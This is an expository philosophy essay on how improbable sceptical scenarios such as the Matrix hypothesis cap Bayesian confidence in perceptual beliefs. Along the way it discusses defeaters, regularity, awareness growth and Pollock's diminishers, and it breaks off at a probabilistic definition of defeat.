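# How improbable sceptical scenarios, such as the Matrix hypothesis, affect confidence in perceptual beliefs

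## Perceptual beliefs, degrees of confidence and sceptical scenarios

The belief "there is a table in front of me" is a perceptual belief, since people usually hold it because they see the table or bump into it. Most of our beliefs about our immediate surroundings are perceptual, and they normally seem perfectly reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) opens with the example of someone who sees a ripe lemon in a supermarket, for whom it seems "eminently reasonable" to believe that a lemon is there. It seems equally reasonable for someone who sees a table to believe that a table is there.

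The belief could still be false even if everything looked the same. You might be dreaming, or a computer might be producing the whole experience through wires to your brain. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, call such a case a sceptical scenario, meaning a situation in which your experience would be as it is now but a large class of your ordinary beliefs would be false. The best-known recent example is the Matrix hypothesis, according to which a computer simulation produces your experiences and always has. Hardly anyone finds it probable, but no experience could conclusively rule it out, because the simulation could have produced that experience too. How much should a possibility like this count when you judge whether there is a table in the room? Part of the answer is arithmetic, which requires a way to measure confidence.

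### Credence, evidence and Bayes' theorem

Belief alone is too coarse a measure, because people are more confident of some beliefs than of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* points out that most people are more confident of their own name than of what they had for breakfast a week ago, even if they would say they believe both. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition.

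Bayesian epistemology studies how credences ought to fit together and change. It starts from the requirement that they behave like probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states this requirement for a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. No credence may be negative, the credences in all the possibilities must add up to 1, and the credence in any proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. So your credence that there is no table must be the sum of your credences in all the possibilities where there is no table, including the dream and computer scenarios.

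One traditional argument that people's confidence should obey these rules uses bets. Suppose you have a credence of 0.75 that there is a table and 0.30 that there is not, and you treat your credences as fair prices. You will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if there is a table, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if there is not. You will then have spent $105 to get back $100, whether or not there is a table. But a person who hates gambling might sensibly refuse both bets, and losing money seems the wrong sort of reason to call a state of mind irrational. Some Bayesians therefore appeal to accuracy instead. They argue that for any credences that break the rules, there is another set that would be closer to the truth however things turned out.

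Credences also change as evidence comes in. The prior is your credence in a hypothesis before you take a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is your credence afterwards. The standard rule for updating is conditionalization, which says that when you learn E and nothing more, your new credence in a hypothesis H should equal your old credence in H given E. The Blackwell Companion chapter *Conditionalization* explains the motivation for the rule. If you thought that H would be probable supposing E, then you should find H probable once you learn E.

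The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works through an example with real figures. J. Doe is a randomly chosen member of the roughly 275 million Americans who were alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of them died during that year, so the prior probability that Doe died is 2.4/275, or 0.0087. You then learn only that Doe was 75 or older. The first step in conditionalizing is to drop every possibility that the evidence excludes, in this case everyone under 75. That leaves about 16.6 million people, of whom 1.36 million died. The second step is to scale up the remaining credences by the same factor until they add up to 1. The posterior is 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. Because the factor is the same, the ratio between the credences in any two remaining possibilities doesn't change.

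Bayes' theorem reaches the same figure by another route, which helps when nobody can simply count cases:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence assuming the hypothesis is true. Here it is the share of the dead who were 75 or older, about 0.57. P(E) is the share of the whole population who were that old, about 0.0604. The posterior, the probability that someone of that age died, is then 0.00873 × 0.57 / 0.0604, which again gives 0.082. It is easy to confuse the likelihood with the posterior, since everyday English uses "likelihood" for any probability, but in this case the likelihood is about 57 per cent and the posterior only about 8 per cent.

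Metcalf (2022) explains in *Bayesianism* that the formula gives a higher posterior when the hypothesis was more probable to begin with, when it predicts the evidence better, and when the evidence was more surprising beforehand.

A second version of the theorem compares two hypotheses directly, and it does without P(E):

posterior ratio = prior ratio × likelihood ratio

For Doe, the rival hypothesis to "died" is "survived". Only about 5.6 per cent of the survivors were 75 or older, against 57 per cent of the dead, so Doe's age multiplies the odds of death by about ten. Doe still very probably survived, because the odds of death were so low at the start. This version is more convenient for sceptical scenarios because you can compare the Matrix hypothesis with the real-world hypothesis, which is that experience comes from an external world roughly as it appears to be, without working out how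 probable your experience was overall.

In the perceptual case, H is "there is a table in front of me" and E is your visual experience as of a table. Before you open your eyes, your credence in H depends on where you think you are; it is higher in a dining room than in a swimming pool. You will very probably have the experience if there is a table and the light is good, and very probably not have it if there is no table, so your posterior credence in H is high. But this calculation needs a prior, which the rules above do not supply. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further constraints. A census supplies the prior in Doe's case, but there are no comparable data on how many people are in the Matrix.

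### From Descartes's dream to the Matrix

The standard scenarios go back to Descartes's *First Meditation* (1641). Descartes wanted to find something certain in the sciences, and planned to set aside every opinion he found reason to doubt. He began with ordinary mistakes about things that are small or far away. These gave him no reason to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in a winter gown with a piece of paper in his hand, but dreams did. He had often dreamt of sitting by the fire in his gown while he was lying undressed in bed, and he could find no conclusive sign that distinguishes waking from sleep.

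Descartes thought the dream argument had a limit. Painters who invent a satyr combine parts of real animals, and even a wholly new creature would need real colours. Dreams must also draw their materials from something real. Shape, number and extension might therefore survive the doubt, and two plus three makes five whether he is asleep or awake. To go further, he considered an all-powerful God who had made no earth or sky but had made everything appear just as it does. He then replaced God with an evil spirit, "supremely powerful and cunning", who devotes all his efforts to deception. The evil spirit puts the whole physical world in doubt, including the table that the dream argument had already put in doubt.

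Bertrand Russell (1912), in *The Existence of Matter*, raised the same worry about a table, asking whether it might be only "a dream-table in a very prolonged dream". Later in the century, philosophers replaced Descartes's demon with a scientist. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, quotes the version that Hilary Putnam made famous in 1981, in which an evil scientist has removed your brain, keeps it alive in a vat of nutrients, and has connected its nerve endings to a computer that gives you the illusion that everything is normal. Wright notes that, on the usual view, this merely changed Descartes's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* likewise describes the vat as modelled on the demon.

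The 1999 film *The Matrix* put a version of the vat on screen. Its hero, Neo, thinks that he lives in a city in 1999, when in reality he is floating in a pod about two centuries later, with machines running the simulation. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, turned the plot into a definition. A matrix is an artificially designed computer simulation of a world, and a person is in one if their mind receives its inputs from the simulation and sends its outputs back to it. The Matrix hypothesis is that I am in a matrix and always have been. The word "always" excludes someone whom a scientist kidnapped last night and who has thirty years of real tables to remember. (Chalmers himself denies that this is a sceptical scenario, because he thinks that a matrix would contain real tables; the more common assumption is that it would contain none.)

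Philosophers sometimes define these scenarios more broadly. In the *Skepticism* entry, a sceptical hypothesis need only describe a case in which you would lack knowledge and which you could not tell apart from one in which you had it. Your belief might even be true. For example, the demon could give a bodiless victim the experience of having hands in front of her and also place a pair of real hands there. Similarly, there could be a real table beside the vat. Such cases are awkward for theories of knowledge, but only scenarios without a table add to the probability that the table is missing.

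The scenarios also differ in how closely they resemble things we know to exist. Everyone has had dreams, whereas philosophers invented the demon for the sake of argument. The computer scenario falls between the two, because computers and simulations exist, but no known simulation contains a human life.

### Defeaters

Evidence for a belief can lose force when more evidence comes in. A defeater is a consideration that removes or reduces a belief's justification. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes the two main kinds by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the belief without itself being a reason to think the belief is false.

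The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of a rebutting defeater and an example of an undercutting one. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that there is a sheep there. The field's owner then tells her that there are no sheep in it, which gives her a rebutting defeater. In the second example, a visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line and believes that they are red. The superintendent then explains that red lamps are shining on them to show up hairline cracks, which gives the visitor an undercutting defeater. The widgets may well be red, since red things also look red in red light, but their looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

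The Matrix hypothesis would count in both ways against your belief that there is a table. If it were true, then on the usual assumption there would be no table, and the computer would have produced your experience whether or not a table existed. But while the superintendent has told the visitor that the lamps are on, nobody has told you that you are in a matrix. You give that possibility only a small credence, so any defeat of your belief should be correspondingly partial.

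It also matters whether you are aware of the defeater. Some philosophers count the fact that the lamps are on as a defeater, even for a visitor who has never heard of them. Such a fact can stop a true belief from being knowledge, but it cannot make the visitor's confidence unreasonable, because the visitor has no idea that the lamps are on.

### Certainty, knowledge and confidence

People who discuss sceptical scenarios often fail to distinguish three questions about the table: whether it is certain that the table is there, whether you know it is there, and how confident you should be that it is. The answers can differ, and an argument that answers one question may not answer the others.

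The word "certain" is ambiguous. In *Knowledge and Certainty*, Stanley (2008) calls someone subjectively certain of a proposition if they have the highest degree of confidence in its truth. Epistemic certainty requires knowledge, or being in a position to know, on evidence that gives the highest degree of justification. Someone can easily have subjective certainty without epistemic certainty. In *Certainty*, Moon imagines a man called Fred who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. Descartes wanted epistemic certainty, and he resolved to withhold assent from anything doubtful as firmly as from what is plainly false. By that standard, a single reason for doubt is enough to withhold assent, however improbable the demon is.

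In the Bayesian framework, complete confidence is a credence of 1, which conditionalization can never lower. If you had a credence of 1 that there is a table in front of you, no evidence to which you had assigned a positive probability could make you less sure, not even putting your hand straight through the wood. Bayesians disagree about whether coherence alone forbids a credence of 1 in a contingent proposition, one that could have been either true or false. Even if coherence allows it, having a credence of 1 that the table is there seems unwise.

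The question about knowledge has received most of the attention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out the usual sceptical argument in three lines. Applied to the table, the first line is that you know there is a table only if you also know you aren't a brain in a vat. The second is that you don't know you aren't one, and the third concludes that you don't know there is a table. None of these lines involves a degree of confidence. Stanley observes that some sceptical arguments do rest on the thesis that knowledge requires certainty. But someone who rejects that thesis still has to explain which line of this argument is wrong.

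A person can also be reasonably confident of something without knowing it even when no sceptical scenario is involved. In an example of Alvin Goldman's, Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. He correctly believes that it is a barn. Most philosophers who discuss the case say that he does not know this, because he would have been wrong had he looked almost anywhere else. Yet he has no reason to suspect a trick, so his high confidence is reasonable.

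Confidence can fall anywhere between certainty and suspended judgement. After giving his reasons for doubt, Descartes conceded that his ordinary opinions were still highly probable, and "much more rational to believe than to deny". He pretended that they were false to counteract habit, and thought this safe because he was seeking knowledge, not deciding how to act. He also had a notion of moral certainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on certainty, meaning assurance sufficient for ordinary life. Russell similarly found no reason whatever to suppose that life is a dream, and accepted the external world "though with a slight doubt derived from dreams".

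So someone can consistently be very confident that there is a table and deny that it is certain. But "very confident" covers a wide range of credences. Both 0.99 and 0.999999 qualify, although the first leaves ten thousand times as much room for doubt.

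## How an improbable scenario limits confidence

If the Matrix hypothesis would make your belief about the table false, then by the rules of probability, your credence in that belief can be no higher than one minus your credence in the hypothesis.

Call the proposition that there is a table H, and the Matrix hypothesis M. In some of the possibilities where H is true you are in a matrix and in the rest you are not, so your credence in H is the sum of two parts:

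P(H) = P(H | not M) × P(not M) + P(H | M) × P(M)

This is the law of total probability. You hold all the credences in it at the same time, here while you are looking at the table. If a matrix contains no real tables (Chalmers would disagree), then P(H | M) is 0, the second term disappears, and P(H) is P(H | not M) × (1 − P(M)). Since P(H | not M) cannot be more than 1, P(H) cannot be more than 1 − P(M). However good the light is, someone with a credence of 0.01 in the Matrix hypothesis can be at most 99 per cent confident that there is a table.

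Suppose that P(H | not M) is 0.999. The missing 0.001 covers ordinary mistakes: the table might be a stage prop, or you might be feverish and seeing things. The results for four different credences in M are:

| Credence in M | Ceiling on credence in H | Credence in H | Credence that there is no table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 0.999999999 | 0.998999999 | 0.001000001 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998001 | 0.001999 |
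| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98901 | 0.01099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

If the Matrix hypothesis has a probability of one in a billion, it barely affects your confidence that there is a table in front of you. Ordinary mistakes account for about a million times as much of your doubt, so switching on a lamp would raise your confidence far more than ruling out the Matrix would. At one in a thousand, the Matrix roughly doubles your doubt. At one in a hundred, it makes your doubt eleven times as large, although you are still almost 99 per cent confident. At 0.5, you should think it slightly more likely than not that no table is there, even when you seem to be looking straight at one in good light.

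You can reduce your doubt about ordinary mistakes by walking round the table and knocking on it. Suppose this raises P(H | not M) from 0.999 to 0.999999. If your credence in M stays at 0.01, your credence in H rises from 0.98901 to 0.989999, just below the ceiling of 0.99. To get past the ceiling, you would have to become less confident of M, but a computer could simulate the feel of the wood as well as its look.

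The same ceiling applies to your beliefs about the chairs, the floor and everything else that M would make false, but the risk from M does not add up across beliefs as the risk of ordinary mistakes does. If you have a thousand beliefs, each with an independent 0.001 chance of being an ordinary mistake, the chance that all of them are true is only about 0.37. Adding a credence of 0.001 in M barely changes that figure, because M would make all thousand beliefs false together.

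### Why bare possibility fixes no number

Applying the formula requires a value for P(M). Sceptics often point out only that the scenario is possible, which is consistent with every row of the table above and so doesn't determine that value.

The principle that every possible scenario must get some credence, called regularity, isn't obviously correct. De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, states it as the requirement that your credence in any proposition be strictly between 0 and 1 unless the proposition is trivially true or trivially false. If regularity is correct and M is possible, your credence in M must be above 0, so the ceiling on your credence in H must be below 1.

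One argument for regularity uses bets. If you were certain that there is a table, you should be willing to accept a bet in which you gain nothing if there is a table and die if there isn't. You could lose this bet but never win it, so your certainty seems foolish. But de Canson notes that it is hard to say what is wrong with the bet without assuming that you shouldn't have been certain. If you are certain that there is a table, you are also certain that you won't lose. An omniscient God would also accept such bets and would never be harmed by them.

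One of the two main objections to regularity is that there can be too many possibilities. A dart could land on any of infinitely many points on a board, and no point seems more probable than another. If you gave each point a credence of one in a million, the total for just over a million points would exceed 1, and any other ordinary positive number leads to the same problem. Some philosophers answer that each point should get an infinitesimal credence, which is greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, argues that this popular answer rests on two mistakes. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves that every way of assigning probabilities has "trouble spots", where a genuine possibility gets zero, an infinitesimal, a vague probability or none at all. De Canson avoids the problem by considering only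 cases with finitely many possibilities, which seems reasonable for someone wondering about a table. Infinitesimals would be little use to a sceptic anyway, since an infinitesimal credence in M would lower your credence in H by less than any ordinary positive number.

The other objection is that nobody who learns anything about the world by conditionalization can obey regularity. When you conditionalize on E, your credence in E becomes 1 and your credence in its negation becomes 0, although the negation is still logically possible. De Canson replaces regularity with a weaker requirement, "humility", which forbids certainty only about empirical matters that you have not observed. Under humility, if you have observed only that there seems to be a table, you must leave some room for doubt about the table itself, because it goes beyond your evidence. But if you have observed the table, you can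 be certain of it and rule out M. A sceptic who wants to use humility must therefore first show that your evidence is limited to appearances.

According to Moretti, in *Global scepticism, underdetermination and metaphysical possibility*, philosophers usually assume that a sceptical scenario must be possible in the sense that the world could really be that way, not just that the story contains no contradictions. Moretti argues that sensory experience gives us no reason to think that the demon or the vat is possible in this sense, and doubts that imagining them does either. If you accept this but aren't certain that they are impossible, you would still give them some credence, but you would have no idea how much.

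Even a positive credence may be too small to matter. Pruss (2021) considers the intuition that a scientific theory should start with a prior that evidence could overcome. People can distinguish only finitely many perceptual states, and each piece of evidence takes time to gather, so if the prior is low enough, there will never be time to confirm the theory. Pruss concludes that we shouldn't give relativity theory a prior of, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Regularity allows that prior because it is above 0. Pruss doesn't demand that every contingent proposition be confirmable, so this argument doesn't rule out giving M such a prior. If your credence in M is still 10⁻¹⁰⁰ when you look at the table, the ceiling on your credence in H is below 1 by an amount too small for anyone to notice.

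### Lowered compared with what?

To say that M lowers your confidence is to compare it with something, and there are at least three things it could be.

Suppose a friend is certain that she is not in the Matrix but agrees with you about everything else. Her credence in the table is 0.999. If your credence in M is 0.01, your credence in the table is 0.98901, about one percentage point lower. Your confidence can be lower than hers without ever having fallen, since you might have had the same credence in M for as long as you can remember.

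You might instead compare your confidence now with your confidence before you received evidence for M. Suppose your credence in M begins at one in a billion, and you then see something that is a thousand times more probable if you are in a matrix than if you are not. The odds of M rise by a factor of a thousand, to about one in a million. If the evidence leaves your ordinary doubts as they were, conditionalizing on it lowers your credence in the table from 0.998999999 to 0.998999001, so in this comparison your confidence does fall.

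Or you might compare yourself now with yourself before you had thought of M. Most people first meet the idea in a film or a philosophy class. Before then they had no credence in it at all, not even a credence of 0. They can't use conditionalization to arrive at one, because it works out new credences from old ones and they had none involving M. They may not have learned anything about the world either.

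### Thinking of a possibility for the first time

Philosophers call this awareness growth. The best-known proposal for dealing with it is reverse Bayesianism, from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Under this proposal, your credences in the old possibilities may shrink to make room for the new one, but the ratios between them must stay the same. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates this with the weather. You have a credence of 0.4 that tomorrow will be cold and rainy and 0.1 that it will be cold and snowy, and then it occurs to you that it might be misty. Cold rain must remain four times as probable as cold snow, so if you give mist a credence of 0.2, the other two fall to 0.32 and 0.08.

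Before you think of M, your credence is 0.999 that there is a table and 0.001 that you are making an ordinary mistake. If you then give M a credence of 0.01 and keep the ratio at 999 to 1, your credences become 0.98901 for the table and 0.00099 for an ordinary mistake. The figure for the table is the same as in the comparison with your friend because keeping the ratio fixed means that your new credences, given that M is false, equal your old ones.

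Fixed ratios don't settle how much credence to give M. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that reverse Bayesianism does not fully determine the new probabilities. You could give M a credence of 0.5, leaving 0.4995 for the table and 0.0005 for an ordinary mistake, and the ratio would still be 999 to 1.

The proposal also has counterexamples. In one of Mahtani's, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob, and so 0.5 that it is a tenant. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally probable, your credence that it is the other tenant must be 0, which is absurd. In the table case, similarly, "there is no table" and "I am making an ordinary mistake"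 both had a credence of 0.001 before you thought of M. If they must stay equal, M must also get a credence of 0.

Keeping the ratios fixed only between the most specific possibilities you had in mind, such as the landlord and Bob, doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose you think that every ten pence coin has a lion on the tails side, and your credence is 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in the lion. You then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The coin is still fair, so your credence in heads should stay at 0.5, and only your credence in the lion should fall to make room for Stonehenge. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by separating two stages. You first revise the set of possibilities, then extend your credences to the new ones.

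Whether M takes its credence from everything, as mist did, or from only one place, as Stonehenge did, depends on whether you had already left room for it. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends the use of a "catch-all" proposition, which covers whatever possibilities you haven't thought of yet. Someone who has been given a book might think that it is a novel, a collection of poems or something else. When she first hears of short stories, she splits "something else" into short stories and the rest. Similarly, suppose your credences were 0.999 for a table, 0.0009 for an ordinary mistake and 0.0001 for something else. M can take its credence from that last 0.0001, and your confidence in the table need not fall, though it was already lower than if you had left nothing for the unknown.

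Critics object that you can't sensibly assign a probability to a proposition when you don't know what it contains. De Canson replies that people do this reasonably. If the person giving the book loves experimental literature, you may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor poetry, even though you can't say what it is. This seems right, but it shows only that such a probability can be reasonable. Once you have thought about M, you might still find that the probability you had left for unknown possibilities was much too small.

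New possibilities can also change the old ratios because they sometimes bear on the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine that you see your partner go into your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, and an affair now seems less probable compared with their simply being good friends. They conclude that rationality does not generally require fixed ratios. Their point has less force in the case of M, because thinking of a computer simulation gives you no reason to revise your view of whether, in the real world, you would be looking at a table or a stage prop. How you came across M may matter more. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) notes that becoming aware of a possibility can itself provide information.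 Hearing about M from a physicist who takes it seriously is different from seeing it in a film.

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, doubts that many rules govern such changes. Pettigrew tries to extend six arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth. Several of them depend on how accurate or useful your old credences lead you to expect your new ones to be. When a possibility is entirely new, your old credences don't cover it, so you can't work this out. Pettigrew also thinks that your old credences bind you only while you still see the world through them. Illness or grief can shake people out of their view of the world, and so can a first encounter with Descartes's demon. Someone who reacts in this way may set their credences from scratch, without keeping the old ratio between their confidence that there is a table and their confidence in the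 alternatives they had already considered. But Pettigrew doesn't think any rule determines when people should be shaken, so a person who hears about the demon and carries on as before isn't irrational either.

### Doubt without new evidence

Schoenfield (2022) argues in *Deferring to Doubt* that reasoning aimed at truth cannot support the intuitive policy of giving up beliefs we have good reason to doubt while ignoring mere reminders that we could be wrong.

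In one of Schoenfield's examples, you are listening to a podcast on your way to work when a fictional story about a kitchen fire makes you worry about your own stove. The story is no evidence that your stove is on, but you still set aside your belief that it is off and ask whether you can recover that belief from your other beliefs. You remember cleaning the stove just before you left, when you would have noticed if it was on, so you keep the belief.

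Sometimes, if you set aside the reasoning behind a belief, you have no other grounds for it. Suppose a detective starts with a credence of 0.5 in the guilt of each of two suspects, works through the night, and correctly concludes that Lucy is the thief. Her partner then tells her that when she is this tired, her conclusions are no better than chance. If she sets aside the night's reasoning, she has no evidence favouring either suspect and returns to 0.5, as many philosophers think she should. Similarly, if you set aside all your beliefs about the external world, you have no grounds left for believing that there is a table in front of you, yet hardly anyone thinks you should therefore give up that belief.

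David Christensen and Katia Vavova explain the difference by saying that the detective has a good independent reason to think she has made a mistake, while you merely lack an independent reason to think you are right about the table.

Schoenfield replies that this distinction cannot help the detective decide, because her starting point settles the matter before she asks what kind of doubt she has. She must decide either with the night's reasoning or without it. If she still relies on it, the fingerprints still point to Lucy, and she can conclude that this was one of the nights when she was lucky. If she has already put it aside, 0.5 is the only sensible credence, whether she has good reason to suspect a mistake or simply has nothing to go on. The argument assumes that conditionalizing on her partner's warning would not lower her credence all the way to 0.5. Schoenfield calls this assumption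 crucial and "not at all obvious", and an earlier draft of *Deferring to Doubt* allows that conditionalizing might reduce her confidence somewhat.

The best reply starts from another of Schoenfield's examples. An engineer is programming a robot to explore Mars, and believes that it will calculate no better than chance when its battery is low. She will want it to discard any result it reaches on a low battery, but not everything it has stored about Earth just because it cannot justify those beliefs after putting them aside. She cares only about accuracy, and she has a good reason to treat the two doubts differently. A well-rested detective could adopt the same policy for herself in advance. Schoenfield objects that this reasoning is open only to people who already trust their beliefs about the external world. That is true, so the reply won't persuade a sceptic. But Christensen and Vavova were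 trying to explain how people who are not sceptics, and who do trust such beliefs, can reasonably treat the two doubts differently. The reply does leave the detective with a problem at three in the morning, when the fingerprints still seem to her to point to Lucy.

The limit on your confidence in the table doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Schoenfield is discussing people who put some of their commitments aside, unlike someone who sees clouds and becomes less confident that there will be a picnic. If your credence in M is 0.01, you can see that your credence in the table can be at most 0.99 without putting anything aside. If the Matrix makes you uneasy, but on reflection you still give it a one in a billion chance, the formula lowers your confidence by only about a billionth.

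## How a weak defeater reduces support without removing it

Under the rules of probability, a sceptical scenario can lower your confidence only slightly. The best-known definition of a defeater, Pollock's original one, doesn't cover such a small loss. On this definition, which Simion calls the classic view in *Defeat*, D defeats E as a reason to believe H when E is a reason to believe H but E and D together are not.

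Sturgeon explains in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* that, in the technical sense used here, E is a reason to believe H if you could become justified in believing H on the basis of E. Such a reason is enough for belief on its own, and D defeats it only if E is no longer enough once you add D.

*Problems for Credulism* gives an example about a pet called Precious. Ernie tells you that Precious is a bird, which supports the belief that Precious can fly. Orna then tells you that Precious is a dog, or Ursula tells you that Ernie is only guessing. Pollock's definition counts either remark as a defeater if the speaker is reliable and sure. But suppose Orna says only that she vaguely remembers someone walking Precious on a lead. You might reasonably still believe that Precious can fly, though less confidently than before. Ernie's testimony and Orna's vague memory together are still a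 reason to believe it, so Orna's remark is not a defeater by Pollock's definition.

Simion lists the definition's failure to cover partial defeat as one of its two main limitations, and doubts that a small repair would fix it. Dutant and Littlejohn, in *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance*, attribute the failure to the technical notion of a reason. Orna's vague memory wouldn't justify you in believing that Precious is a dog, so it isn't a reason in Pollock's sense, but it still gives that belief some support. Even complete defeat doesn't require a reason in this sense, because if your evidence is only just good enough for belief, very weak opposing evidence can make it insufficient. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, accordingly uses "defeat" for both a reduction in support and its loss.

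The definition is also symmetric, because "E and D together are not a reason to believe H" means the same if you swap E and D. *Defeat Reconsidered* (2013) infers that if E and D would each support H alone, D defeats E's support exactly when E defeats D's, and rejects this result as counterintuitive.

### Diminishers

Pollock (2001) argues in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* that a defeater too weak to defeat a conclusion outright can still lower its degree of justification. He calls such a defeater a diminisher. Until the mid-1990s, he had held that a defeater weaker than its target has no effect on it.

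To say how much a diminisher takes away, the theory needs a way to measure the strength of arguments. Pollock adopts the weakest-link principle, on which an argument is as strong as its weakest part, whether that is a premise or a step of reasoning. Probabilities behave differently. A hundred independent premises with a probability of 0.99 each have a probability of only 0.37 of all being true, yet an engineer building a bridge will happily use a hundred measurements to calculate the size of a girder. (Engineers also add a safety margin, which suggests that they expect small errors to accumulate.)

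Pollock also denies that separate arguments for the same conclusion add up. If Brown and Smith both tell you that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, you normally have better grounds for believing it than if only Brown had told you. But Pollock holds that this is because you have a single new argument, based on how often people are right when they agree. In a community where people confirm each other's stories only when the stories are invented, Smith's report would leave you with weaker grounds than Brown's report alone.

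Pollock makes three assumptions about how much strength an argument keeps when another argument supports the opposite conclusion. An opposing argument of strength 0 changes nothing. An opposing argument at least as strong as the first reduces the first's strength to 0. Adding the same amount to both strengths does not change the result. So an argument of strength 5 opposed by one of strength 2 keeps as much strength as an argument of strength 3 opposed by one of strength 0, which is 3. In general, an argument of strength x opposed by a weaker argument of strength y keeps a strength of x − y.

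Pollock's main evidence for diminishers comes from two biased lotteries. In both, ticket 1 has a one in a million chance of winning. The first lottery has nine other tickets, each with about a 0.11 probability of winning. The second has thousands of others, each with a 0.000011 probability. (Pollock says there are 10,000 tickets, but these probabilities would require about 91,000.) Some ticket must win, so the reasons for thinking that each of the others will lose combine into an argument that ticket 1 will win. In the second lottery, those reasons are nearly as good as the reason for thinking that ticket 1 will lose, so Pollock finds the belief that it will lose much less justified than in the first.

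Pollock measures the strength of an argument by the logarithm of the odds it gives its conclusion, so odds of 10 to 1 have a strength of 1 and odds of 100 to 1 have a strength of 2. The argument that ticket 1 will lose has a strength of 6 in both lotteries. The opposing argument has a strength of 0.90 in the first and 4.96 in the second. Subtracting these from 6 leaves 5.10 and 1.04, which correspond to probabilities of 0.999992 and 0.917. Pollock concludes that you may believe that ticket 1 will lose in the first lottery but not in the second.

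This is hard to accept, because the chance that ticket 1 will win is one in a million in both lotteries. If your credence that it will lose were 0.917, you would pay $8 for a one in a million chance of a $100 prize. Pollock doesn't equate degrees of justification with credences, but it is difficult to see why you should be reluctant to believe that such a ticket will lose. Orna's vague memory is a better example of a diminisher than the lotteries.

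Wei and Prakken, in *An analysis of critical-link semantics with variable degrees of justification*, object to the subtraction rule. Smith says that it is raining and Jones says that it is not. If they are equally reliable, the rule gives both conclusions a strength of 0. If Smith is much more reliable, "it is not raining" still gets 0, although it is surely in a worse position than when the witnesses were equally reliable. Wei and Prakken measure strength from 0 to 1 and replace x − y with x(1 − y) when y is no greater than x. If both witnesses have a strength of 0.8, each conclusion then gets 0.16.

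Bayes' theorem avoids the problem more simply, because it lets the probability of the less supported claim fall below 0.5. Suppose that rain was as likely as not beforehand, that Smith is right 90 per cent of the time and Jones 80 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. Then the probability of rain is 0.69 and that of no rain is 0.31. If Smith and Jones were equally reliable, both probabilities would be 0.5. Pollock's scale assigns a strength of 0 to a probability of 0.5 and to every probability below it, so it can't distinguish a tie from a defeat.

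### Collaborative defeat

Two defeaters that are each too weak to defeat a conclusion can sometimes defeat it together, which Pollock calls collaborative defeat. Suppose an insurer is estimating the probability that Helen will have a car accident within a year. The rate is 0.03 for female drivers in general and 0.1 for reckless ones. The insurer knows that Helen is female and has good but weaker grounds for thinking that she is reckless. The better estimate is clearly 0.1. But the argument for 0.1 depends on the belief that she is reckless, so by the weakest-link principle it is weaker than the argument for 0.03.

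Suppose the argument for 0.03 has a strength of 10 and the argument for 0.1 has a strength of 7. If they only oppose each other, the argument for 0.03 keeps a strength of 3 and the argument for 0.1 keeps none, which is the wrong result. Helen's recklessness also provides an undercutting defeater for the argument for 0.03, because the rate for all female drivers is a poor guide to the rate for reckless ones. This defeater also has a strength of 7, and it first reduces the argument for 0.03 from 10 to 3. The argument for 0.1 then outweighs the argument for 0.03 and keeps a strength of 4.

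Pollock lets only some defeaters contribute in this way. He sorts a conclusion's defeaters by whether their own standing depends on that conclusion, and counts only the strongest of each sort. A rebutting defeater always depends on the conclusion it attacks, because the conclusion attacks it in return, but an undercutting defeater often doesn't. So a rebutting and an undercutting defeater can combine, but two independent undercutting defeaters of strength 3 can't together defeat a conclusion of strength 5.

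A Bayesian insurer wouldn't need a special rule for Helen. If the insurer is 90 per cent sure that she is reckless, and the rate is 0.1 for reckless drivers and 0.02 for other female drivers, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.092. The weaker grounds for calling her reckless slightly lower the estimate from 0.1, as they should.

### Defeat as lowered probability

Verheij, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, argues that standard probability theory can accommodate Pollock's reasons and defeaters, including the puzzles that made Pollock distrust probabilities. The basic idea is that D defeats the support that E gives H if H is less probable given both E and D than given E alone:

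P(H | E and D) < P(H | E)

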